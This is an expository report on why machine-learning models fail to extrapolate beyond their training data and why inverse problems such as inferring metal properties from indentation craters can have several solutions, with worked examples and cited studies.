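# Extrapolation beyond training data in machine learning, and the difficulty of inverse problems with several solutions

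## Training data, forward models and inverse problems

In machine learning, a program fits a mathematical function to examples and uses it to make predictions about new cases. Extrapolation is prediction outside the region that the examples cover. It often goes wrong because many functions that agree on the examples give different predictions elsewhere. An inverse problem is the task of finding what produced a given measurement. Many inverse problems have more than one correct answer, which makes them hard even when data are plentiful. The two difficulties often occur together, for instance when engineers train a model on simulated metals and then use it to work out the properties of a real one.

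### Fitting a function to examples

Most of what follows concerns supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input $x$ with the correct output $y$. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, introduce the idea with a particle detector. The input is a list of energy readings from the detector's sensors, and the output is a label, 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. There is no explicit formula for how likely each pattern of readings is, but physicists can use a simulator to generate labelled examples of both particles.

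The model is a family of functions $f_\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different function. To choose among them one needs a measure of error, and this is the job of the loss function, which compares a single prediction with the correct output. A common choice is the squared loss, $(y - f_\phi(x))^2$. (It has a side effect that matters later: where one input has several right outputs, the best-scoring prediction is their average.) Averaging the loss over all $n$ training examples gives the training loss:

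$$R_{emp}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_\phi(x_i))^2$$

Training means making this number small. The usual method is gradient descent. The program computes how steeply the training loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, moves every parameter a small step downhill, and repeats:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \lambda \nabla R_{emp}(\phi_t)$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ controls the size of the step. For example, suppose the model $f(x) = ax$ has one parameter, $a$, and one training example, $x = 2$ and $y = 6$. Starting from $a = 1$, the prediction is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is $-16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the first step moves $a$ to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step moves $a$ to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A modern model has thousands to billions of parameters, but the procedure is the same and uses only the training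 examples.

### What a test score measures

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly, including their accidental quirks, and still do badly on others. This failure is called overfitting. To check for it, practitioners set aside some examples before training, called the test set, and measure the trained model's average loss on them. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set to make any decision about the model. Practitioners keep a separate validation set for choosing between designs or deciding when to stop training.

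The test score has an exact meaning, and the meaning shows its limits. Suppose that all the examples, those for training and those for testing, are independent draws from a single probability distribution $p(x,y)$, the training distribution. The test score is then an estimate of a quantity called the risk, the expected loss of the model $f$:

$$R[f] = \int L(y, f(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy$$

Here $L$ is the loss function, and $p(x,y)$ weights each error by how often the distribution produces such a case. Where $p$ is zero, a model could make large errors without affecting its risk. A larger test set from the same source would not reveal these errors, so a good test score is evidence only about inputs like the training inputs.

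Statisticians call the assumption behind this "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. *Lecture notes* (2026), from a course that starts from Gaussian processes, illustrates it with a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. If some pictures of toads have strayed into the collection, they come from a different distribution, so the data are no longer identically distributed. The notes treat the assumption as reasonable and equivalent to working with a clean data set. That is fair for curated data, but the assumption is much less secure for data the model receives after training.

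A mismatch can arise even when the inputs are familiar. Suppose the electron-proton classifier is trained on equal numbers of each particle, then applied to a beam in which only one particle in a hundred is a proton. Each particle still produces the same kinds of readings, but the proportions of the particles have changed. By Bayes' theorem, a reading to which the classifier assigns a 90% probability of "proton" now has a true probability of about 8%. Physicists can correct for this if they know the proportions in both the training data and the beam, but often they do not. Duarte and colleagues identify the real source of systematic uncertainty as the difference between the data used to measure a classifier's performance and the data to which it is applied.

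Engineers are used to asking for models that hold beyond the data used to fit them. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, gives the example of a structural engineer who takes the stiffness of a material from a test on a small sample. The engineer does not need to know exactly how the laboratory deformed the sample, because the equations of elasticity hold far beyond that one test. Rowan reserves the word "generalization" for accuracy outside the training region, although researchers disagree about where the "inside" of a data set ends. Most machine learning researchers use the word in a weaker sense, for accuracy on unseen inputs that are statistically similar to the training ones.

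### Neural networks and the ReLU

A neural network is one particular family of adjustable functions. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, define it in just this way: before training there is a whole family of continuous functions, indexed by adjustable weights, and training picks out one member. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function $g$, the activation function:

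$$x_j^{(l)} = g\left(\sum_i w_{j,i}^{(l)}\, x_i^{(l-1)} + b_j^{(l)}\right)$$

The superscript $l$ indicates the layer, and the subscript $j$ indicates the unit within that layer. The weights $w$ and biases $b$ are the parameters that training adjusts.

The activation function matters because without it a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight lines and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

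$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A unit's output is zero below a threshold and a straight line above it. For example, a unit with one input, weight 2 and bias $-6$ gives zero until $x$ reaches 3 and then rises with slope 2. Adding many such units, each with its own threshold and slope, produces a chain of straight segments with a corner at each unit's threshold. With enough segments, the chain can follow any continuous curve as closely as needed over a limited range.

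### Forward models, surrogates and inverse problems

A forward model maps causes to observations. For example, in indentation testing, a standard way to probe metals, a machine presses a hard tip into the surface and withdraws it, leaving a tiny crater with a raised rim. Chen (2023), in *Physics-Enhanced Multi-fidelity Learning for Optical Surface Imprint*, describes both the forward and inverse problems for this test. The forward problem is to predict the crater from the metal's stress-strain curve (how far it deforms under a given load). In theory, the curve and the laws of mechanics determine both the crater's shape and the record of force against depth. The inverse problem, which people who test materials need to solve, is to infer the curve from the crater.

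Even the forward calculation is slow. Engineers use finite element simulation, which divides the metal into small cells and solves the equations of mechanics across all of them. On a 16-core processor, Chen's two-dimensional simulations, with 3,449 cells, took about ten minutes each, and the three-dimensional ones, with 223,292 cells, took six hours. An inverse search may need many thousands of forward runs, which would take too long with these simulations.

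A surrogate, which is a fast, learned approximation of the forward model, avoids this problem. To build one, researchers run the slow simulator on a selection of inputs and fit a network to the inputs and outputs. *Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Modelling for Efficient Inverse Analysis of Micro-Indentation Response* (2026), by a team from Ruhr University Bochum and three partner organisations, describes a metal by eight parameters covering its yield stress, hardening and creep under sustained load. The team chose three values for each parameter and simulated every combination, a total of $3^8 = 6{,}561$ runs. The resulting surrogates were not reliable enough, so the team added about 1,900 runs at random values between the original ones, which improved accuracy significantly. Separate networks then predicted the maximum force, the movement of the tip over time and the profile of the crater.

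On 254 simulations not used to train the networks, the error in the maximum force averaged 0.7%, with a worst case of about 5%. These errors are small, but all 254 test metals lay between the grid points of the original design, so the tests measured accuracy only within the training range, the region of parameters that the training examples cover. Every simulation also fixed the metal's elastic stiffness at 211 gigapascals, a value typical of steel, so the tests did not measure the error for aluminium, which is about a third as stiff.

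Given a surrogate, the inverse problem becomes a search. Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, write the forward model as $y = f(x)$, where $y$ is the measurement and $x$ the hidden cause. The task is to find an $x$ that gives the measured $y$. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) describes this as running a simulator "backwards". The Bochum team used a genetic algorithm that proposes candidate sets of parameters, compares the surrogate's predictions with the target, and repeatedly refines the closest matches.

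When the team matched only the maximum force, the search returned several quite different sets of parameters that fitted about equally well, because a single number cannot determine eight unknowns. Matching the full curves worked much better, with a median error below 1% for three of the eight parameters. However, this test was fairly easy because the target curves came from the surrogates themselves, not from the simulator or a laboratory. A perfect match was therefore certain to exist, which is not guaranteed for a real measurement.

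### Hadamard's three conditions

Mathematicians have a standard vocabulary for what can go wrong here. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, give the usual definition, which they trace to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902. A problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- Existence: there is at least one solution.
- Uniqueness: there is at most one solution.
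- Stability: the solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

A problem that breaks any of these is ill-posed. Forward problems are generally well-posed, and inverse problems typically are not.

Hadamard's own account was less tidy. In lectures given at Columbia University in 1911 and published as *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915), he used the term "correctly set" and took school algebra as his model, where a sound problem has as many conditions as unknowns. Such problems have solutions "in a finite number", and exactly one if the equations are linear. He introduced the demand for stability when discussing physics, arguing that a calculation whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting" can have no meaning in applications, since every real measurement contains some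 error.

Small systems of equations are enough to show each condition failing. Two measurements of one unknown, $u = 1$ and $u = 1.1$, have no exact solution, and noise in repeated measurements regularly produces this situation. One measurement of two unknowns, $u_1 + u_2 = 3$, has infinitely many. For instability, take the pair

$$u_1 + u_2 = 2, \qquad u_1 + 1.001\,u_2 = 2.001$$

which has the single solution $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 1$. Change the last figure from 2.001 to 2.002, a shift of one part in two thousand, and the solution jumps to $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 2$. Sharpening a blurred photograph runs into the same trouble on a larger scale. Blurring almost erases fine detail, so undoing the blur means multiplying the fine detail by enormous factors, and these multiply the camera noise as well.

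A neural network made of continuous parts is itself continuous, so its outputs for two measurements draw together as the measurements do. Leonov and Lukyanenko use this to prove a limit on what standard networks can do. The true solutions for two measurements can differ by no more than the change in the network's output plus twice its worst-case error. If the worst-case error could be shrunk to zero over a sequence of networks, the true solutions would also have to draw together as the measurements did, and the problem would be stable. So where the true inverse jumps, some error remains however long one trains. They propose making the method depend explicitly on the size of the error in the data, which standard training does not do. The proof assumes that each measurement has exactly one solution, so it does not cover problems with several.

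Indentation is an example of an inverse problem whose solution may not be unique in practice. Chen used a surrogate to look for pairs of metals with nearly the same response, then checked the candidates in the full simulator. In one such pair, the elastic stiffness differs by 1.5%, the yield stress by about 9%, and the hardening exponent by about a quarter, yet the force-depth curves are almost the same. The craters differ somewhat at the top of the rim, and adding the rim's shape to the measurements removed most of the ambiguity. Whether two such metals can be distinguished depends on the precision of the instrument, because even when a problem has a unique mathematical solution, many solutions may fit noisy data.

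### The running example

The simplest equation that shows both difficulties is

$$y = x^2$$

The forward question has one answer for every $x$. If $x$ is 3, for example, then $y$ is 9. The inverse question has two answers for every positive $y$, $+\sqrt{y}$ and $-\sqrt{y}$, so if $y$ is 9, then $x$ may be 3 or $-3$. Hadamard notes in a footnote that this equation has no solution for some values of the known quantity and two for others.

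Two questions about this equation recur throughout the rest of this report. First, if a model is trained on pairs of $x$ and $x^2$ from a limited range, what does it output for an $x$ outside that range? Second, if the task is to recover $x$ from $y$, what does the model output when two values of $x$ are correct?

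## What counts as extrapolation

Suppose the training pairs for $y = x^2$ cover every $x$ from $-3$ to 3. A prediction at $x = 2.5$ is then clearly interpolation, and one at $x = 4$ is clearly extrapolation. But most real models have many inputs and patchy data. Researchers use at least four criteria to separate interpolation from extrapolation in these models, and the same prediction often counts as interpolation under one criterion and extrapolation under another.

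### Four criteria

The most common criterion is geometric. The convex hull of the training inputs is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new input $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training inputs $x_i$:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

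A computer can quickly check whether such weights exist without working out the hull's shape. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this definition and notes in a footnote that its authors were surprised to find no earlier one in the machine learning literature.

A statistician might instead define extrapolation by the support, the set of inputs around which the training distribution places some probability. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) treats prediction outside the support as extrapolation. One problem is that we observe only a sample, not the support itself. Another is that a bell curve places some probability around every number, so no input is outside its support, even one ten standard deviations from the mean that no realistic sample would contain.

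Density avoids this second problem. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe interpolation as prediction in regions where the density of training data is high enough. A standard way to estimate density is to place a small bump of probability on every training point and add up the bumps, which gives a kernel density estimate. Someone has to choose the width of the bumps and the density that counts as "high enough", and the answer can depend on both. A cheaper substitute is the Mahalanobis distance,

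$$d^2(x) = (x - \mu)^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. It measures how far $x$ is from the average, in units of the data's own spread in that direction.

The fourth criterion applies the same kinds of measurement to the input's learned representation, or embedding, which often means the list of numbers in a neural network's last layer before the output. Two photographs of the same cat may differ in every pixel and still have nearly the same representation. By this criterion, a prediction is extrapolation if the input's representation is far from those of the training data.

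The first three criteria also depend on the choice of input features. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) splits data on dry bulk ships into quartiles and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the test ships for three sets of features. In the same split, the test ships could be out of support for one feature set but not for another. Changing the features can turn extrapolation into interpolation. For example, an angle of 370 degrees is outside the range of training data that stops at 360, but its sine and cosine are within range. Pooling data has a similar effect, since a record temperature at one weather station may be an ordinary reading at another.

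### Three hard cases

If the middle of the training range is removed, so that the data for $y = x^2$ cover only $-3$ to $-1$ and 1 to 3, the point $x = 0$ is inside the hull but outside the support, and the density there is zero. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero because 0 is the average of the inputs, so by this measure a point with no data near it is perfectly typical.

A simple model that joins the data with straight lines and continues the final slope beyond the ends gives 1 at $x = 0$, inside the gap, where the truth is 0. At $x = 4$ it gives 15, where the truth is 16. Both points are one unit from the nearest data and both errors are 1, although only the second point is outside the hull. The hull matters more further out, because the error inside the gap cannot exceed 1, with data at both ends, while the error beyond the range grows as the square of the distance and reaches 100 at $x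 = 13$. *Everything all at once* (2025), on mixtures of environmental pollutants, takes a similar view. It accepts that regions inside the hull may have little or no support but treats prediction there as more palatable than prediction beyond the hull. That reassurance depends on the true function being smooth, since the model would entirely miss a narrow spike at zero.

A new combination of familiar values is a harder case. Suppose the training metals all lie on a line from weak with little hardening to strong with a lot of hardening, and the test metal is strong with little hardening. Both of its values are within the range of the data, so checking each input separately would find nothing unusual. But the combination is outside the hull and the support, and in a region of low density. Its position in a learned representation depends on what the model has learned. Strength and hardening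 always rose together in training, so a model could fit the data perfectly using only their sum, and the new metal's sum is in the middle of the familiar range. If the true answer depends on their difference, the prediction will be wrong even though the metal's position in the representation looks normal. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites a similar failure with photographs, in which an image classifier did not recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass.

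The third case is a point just outside the hull but close to data, such as $x = 3.01$ when the data stop at 3. This is extrapolation by the hull criterion, but almost any sensible model will do well there. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) point out that predicting at such a point may well be easier than predicting in a sparse region inside the hull.

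| Criterion | Gap in the middle | New combination | Just outside the hull, near data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Support | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Depends on the true distribution |
| Density | Extrapolation | Extrapolation | Usually interpolation |
| Learned representation | Depends on the features | Depends on the features | Usually interpolation |

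The hull still has some practical value. Barbiero and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public data sets and scored the test points inside and outside the hull separately, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, averaged 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. All three did worse outside the hull but still performed fairly well. Points outside the hull also tend to be in sparser regions, and the experiment does not show whether the sparsity or being outside the hull lowers the score.

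### Why nearly every image lies outside the hull

The hull criterion works poorly when there are many inputs. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of a realistic data set. By their definition, nearly every prediction a modern image classifier makes is extrapolation.

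This happens because a point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and each added dimension supplies more directions. Random points also tend to lie near the edge of a high-dimensional region. The part within nine tenths of the radius makes up 81% of a disc's area but only about one part in 38,000 of a 100-dimensional ball's volume. Nearly all points in the ball are therefore close to the surface, where it is hard for other points to surround them.

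Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem on this, which they credit to the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi. Draw $N$ training points and one new point uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point is in the hull of the others goes to zero if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

The sample therefore has to grow at least exponentially with the dimension. For $d = 100$, the bound is about 11 trillion points. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. For $d = 3{,}072$, the bound has 459 digits.

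Photographs are far more regular than uniform draws from a ball, so the team tested whether this regularity puts more of them inside the hull. They took images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs) and either cropped them to a small central patch or reduced them to a blurred, coarser version. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions kept increased, and was negligible well before the full image size.

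Interpolation also became rare in learned representations as the number of dimensions grew. The researchers passed ImageNet images through a trained network with a 512-number representation and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images were inside the hull, but this fell to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far CIFAR-10 test images are from the convex hull of the training set. Finding the nearest point of the hull to each test image required optimizing one weight for each of the 50,000 training images. Every test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, measured in pixel values, compared with a hull diameter of 13,621 and an average distance of 4,838 between two training images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation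 Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, give the average distance from the test images to the hull as 10% of its diameter. In a table of financial data from the company FICO, only 54% of the test points were outside the hull, at an average distance of 1.5% of its diameter.

So image classifiers do extrapolate in the hull sense, but only modestly. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this from extrapolation outside the scope of the training data, such as using a model trained on pictures of shoes to find tumours in liver scans. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on a notion of "scope" that the hull does not define.

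### The objection to the hull

If all or nearly all test images are outside the hull, being outside it cannot explain why a classifier gets some of them right and others wrong. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that interpolation and extrapolation, as usually defined, are poor indicators of how well a model will do on new data, and they call for geometric definitions that predict performance better.

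Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the convex hull of the training images, and a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. Moving the images onto the hull made them harder to classify because each became a blend of training images, often too vague for a person to recognise. The hull also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat image and a truck image, which does not show any particular object.

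Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the hull had been drawn in the wrong space. If training points lie along a semicircle, a new point on the arc between two of them is off the straight line that joins them and so outside the hull, even though it lies between them along the arc. Images may similarly lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, or manifold. To look for such a surface, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed their 128-number representations with an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

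This result arises partly because tens of thousands of points in eight dimensions will enclose most new ones. Balestriero and colleagues had also shown that compression can mislead. They used eight standard methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of all the others, but many looked surrounded in the pictures. Still, the autoencoder kept the information that the classifier needed, which an arbitrary projection would not do.

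Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, for a given number of compressed dimensions, the share of test images inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy. But the nearer a test image was to the training data, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this pattern was stronger in the better models. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, considers both sides of the dispute probably right: most predictions are outside the hull of the raw data but close to interpolation on the manifold. That seems correct, and it means the dispute is largely about which space to measure in. For predicting errors, distance and density in a good representation look more promising than whether a point is inside the hull.

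### Zero training error and distribution shift

Researchers say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when its training error is zero, meaning that its curve passes through every training point. The term describes the fit to training examples, not where new examples lie, so a network in this regime may still have to extrapolate. It can also be badly overfitted. Yousefzadeh and Mollick note that image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy no better than guessing.

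Distribution shift is a change in the data's distribution, and it can happen without any new kind of input. Suppose a model learned $x^2$ mostly from values near 0, with only a few near 3, and is then used mostly on values near 3. Every input is within the support of the training distribution, but the average error may rise because the model had few examples there. This is usually called covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same.

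A change in that relation itself is called concept shift. If someone recalibrates an instrument so that it reports $x^2 + 1$, a model trained on the old readings will be wrong by 1 everywhere, including at its training points. The particle beam with few protons has a similar effect, because the same sensor reading now implies a different probability of "proton". None of the four criteria can detect this kind of change, because they depend only on the inputs.

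Extrapolation can also occur without distribution shift. Engelke and colleagues study the case where a test point comes from the training distribution but is more extreme than anything in the sample. Such points are rare but will eventually appear. "Out-of-distribution" and "extrapolation" therefore overlap but don't mean the same thing, and confusing them has affected how scientists test their models.

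### Seven hundred tests in materials science

Materials scientists want models that work for compounds nobody has made. A common test is to remove a whole family of materials from the training data and see how well the model predicts that family's properties. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They used three databases of computed properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries. Each test held out every material with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain crystal symmetry (at one of three levels of detail). They skipped families with fewer than 200 materials. The models mainly predicted formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is relative to its separate elements.

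Most of the tasks were easy. The researchers scored models by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the test set's average. When they held out one element at a time from the 146,000-entry database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, which treats a crystal as a network of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks. Boosted decision trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 for every held-out crystal symmetry in the finest grouping. The failures were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, and $R^2$ could be negative for hydrogen and fluorine.

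To find out why, Li and colleagues measured coverage in the models' own representations. They reduced each material's representation to two dimensions with UMAP and computed a kernel density estimate from the training materials. A test material counted as covered if the density at its position was above a fixed threshold. When they held out magnesium compounds from the smallest database, 76% of those compounds were covered. When they held out oxygen compounds, 87% were not covered, and predictions for these had an $R^2$ close to 0, compared with above 0.9 for the covered ones.

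In a well-known earlier result, large models trained on simpler compounds made accurate predictions for compounds of five or more elements, which other researchers presented as an emergent ability. Li and colleagues applied the same measurement to these compounds and found that 92% were covered by the training data. The test was mostly interpolation, because the representation had already placed these new combinations of familiar values close to the training data.

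A compound of an unseen element can still resemble the training data, because most of the models describe an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, and a missing element's values usually fall between those of its neighbours. A language model in the comparison read each element as a separate text symbol, so it lacked this information, and it performed worst on most of the held-out elements. Held-out crystal symmetries are easy because a slight distortion of a cubic crystal puts it into another symmetry class while leaving almost every atom where it was, so near-copies of the held-out structures remain in the training data.

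On the hard tasks, more training data helped little and sometimes made predictions worse. With fluorine held out, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made the predictions for fluorine compounds worse. With hydrogen held out of the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training materials raised the average error on hydrogen compounds fivefold, while the error on ordinary test materials kept falling. Longer training had a similar effect. None of the extra materials contained the missing element, so the models fitted more closely to chemical patterns that hydrogen does not follow. On the five-element task, where coverage was good, more data steadily reduced the error.

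The coverage measure may overstate the share of "covered" materials, because UMAP belongs to the same family of methods as those that made the corners of a cube look surrounded. The measure also depends on a chosen threshold, and density did not track individual errors closely. But density separated good predictions from bad ones within a single held-out element, which the element's name could not do.

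### New inputs and new outputs

All four criteria concern inputs. Predicting an output beyond any in the training data is a separate difficulty. For $y = x^2$, the two difficulties occur together, since $x = 4$ is a new input and 16 is a new output. For $y = \sin x$, new inputs never give new outputs once the training data cover a full period. Engelke and colleagues treat the two cases separately, and include problems in which the inputs are ordinary and the output is extreme, such as estimating the size of a flood larger than any on record.

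Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, compared the two experimentally. They used 9,024 layered compounds important for batteries, each made of one of 188 host structures with one of 48 elements inserted between the layers. They divided the compounds in four ways: at random; by host, so that the test hosts were new; by formation energy, training only on values from $-1.7$ to 0.1 electronvolts per atom and testing outside that range; and by a combination of host and energy. One model was a graph network trained end to end, with every layer adjusted to the task. The other, which they proposed, fitted a simple regression to fixed features from three networks trained earlier on other data. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in electronvolts per atom.

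| Test compounds | Fixed features, simple regression | Network trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| New host structures | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| New hosts and extreme energies | 0.199 | 0.308 |

New structures roughly doubled the error of both models. New output values multiplied the error by about four for the simple regression and by six for the end-to-end network, whose predictions stayed close to the energies it had seen in training. The combined test was no harder than the energy test, probably because Sugiura and Mizoguchi moved a whole host family into the test set if even one member had an extreme energy, so the set also included compounds with ordinary energies. The split by energy also does not test new outputs alone, since compounds with extreme energies are likely to have unusual chemistry.

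The choice of score also affects which test looks harder. The simple regression's error was twice as large on extreme energies as on new hosts, but its $R^2$ was higher (0.975 compared with 0.969). This happened because $R^2$ compares the error with the spread of the test values, and extreme energies are widely spread.

A test on later data gave a larger gap. The pair trained both models on alloys from a 2018 database, with energies up to 1.575 electronvolts per atom, and tested them on a 2021 version with energies up to 4.416. The end-to-end network's error was 0.332 for alloys within the 2018 range and 2.778 for those above it, more than eight times as large. The simple regression's errors were much lower, but they also rose, from 0.151 to 0.881.

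Among the new hosts, two kinds of compound stood out for their large errors. One contained layers of yttrium and oxygen, and the training data had very few yttrium compounds. The other was based on graphite. Carbon was common in the training data, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host, and its electrons spread across whole layers instead of staying near particular atoms. Sugiura and Mizoguchi call these cases "discontinuous" extrapolation, a jump to a different kind of bonding, as opposed to continuing a familiar trend to more extreme values. Checking for elements missing from the training data would not have identified either case, since both yttrium and carbon were present.

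## Why data from one region do not settle the answer in another

A model can be wrong outside its training range even when training succeeded and the data were clean. The argument is that many functions agree on the training range, that they differ outside it, and that no score computed within the range can be used to choose among them. The first two premises are easy to prove, but the third holds only under certain conditions, and most objections concern those conditions.

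Suppose again that the training data are pairs of $x$ and $x^2$, with $x$ between $-3$ and 3, and consider the family of functions

$$g_c(x) = x^2 + c\,\max(0, |x| - 3)^4$$

The second term is zero throughout the training range, so every function in the family fits the data perfectly, whatever the value of $c$. At $x = 4$ the function equals $16 + c$, which can be any number. The curves continue smoothly past the edge of the training range.

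Suppose we train this family by gradient descent, with $c$ as an adjustable parameter. The training loss does not depend on $c$, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero and training never changes $c$. The prediction at $x = 4$ therefore depends entirely on the starting value of $c$. Every $c$ also gets the same score on a test set from the same range as the training data.

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) call extrapolation ill-posed because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the training domain. This violates Hadamard's condition that a well-posed problem has a unique solution.

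### A bound on any test

Exact agreement is an extreme case. Two rival functions usually differ a little inside the training range, and enough data might then show which is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, worked out how much is enough. They call two processes $P_1$ and $P_2$ observationally equivalent, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$:

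$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(P_1(x) - P_2(x))^2\right]} \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose that one of the two processes generated $n$ measurements, each with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone who knows both functions exactly has to say which one it was. Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for when $P_1$ is the truth and one for when $P_2$ is. Aguilar and colleagues prove that the lower of the two cannot exceed

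$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. (They take the lower rate because a rule that always answers "$P_1$" is right every time $P_1$ is the truth.)

In the proof, each function's predictions at the $n$ measured inputs form a point in $n$-dimensional space. Noise scatters the measurements around the true point. The best rule picks whichever point is nearer to the measurements, and it fails only when noise moves them more than halfway towards the wrong point. If the points are a distance $S$ apart, the rule is right with probability $\Phi(S/2\sigma)$. On average $S^2$ is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and because this probability rises more and more slowly as $S^2$ grows, its average over random inputs cannot exceed the bound.

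For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and $\sigma$ be 0.2, so that the noise is twenty times the typical difference. With 100 measurements the bound is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%, which is slightly better than chance. With 1,000 it is 79%, and with 10,000 it is about 99%. Halving the difference between the functions quadruples the data needed for the same bound. If the difference is zero, as it is for the family $g_c$, the bound stays at 50% for any amount of data.

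More data from inside the training range help only if the candidate solutions differ measurably there. This fits the earlier tests on hydrogen compounds, where adding training materials without hydrogen made the predictions worse.

The bound is also generous, because it assumes both candidate functions are known exactly, while a network has to learn a function. But it is a limit only where noise is large compared with $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With noise-free measurements, any difference at a measured input distinguishes two known functions.

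### The sine and a ninth-degree polynomial

The main example in the same paper is a pair of functions that are nearly the same on one interval and wildly different on the next. One is $\sin x$. The other is the sum of the first five terms of its Taylor series:

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the root-mean-square difference between the polynomial and the sine is 0.0016, or about 0.2% of the size of the sine. Further out, the sine keeps oscillating between $-1$ and 1, while the polynomial reaches about 12 at $2\pi$ and about 800 at $3\pi$.

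Aguilar and colleagues trained two versions of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free values of the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. The versions differed only in their input, which was $x$ for one and the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ for the other. Error is the average absolute difference from the true value, as a percentage of the average absolute true value, so a model that always answers zero scores 100%. Inside the training range, both versions had an error of 0.3%. Outside it, the error was 155.9% with $x$ as input and 0.3% with the sine and cosine.

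The second version did well because the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ give the same point. Every test input therefore fell within the region that the training inputs had covered. The experiment is a poor test of what networks can do, because the first input, $\sin x$, is itself the answer, which left the network almost nothing to learn. But it does show that the researchers supplied the correct continuation when they chose the inputs, since the training data were the same in both cases.

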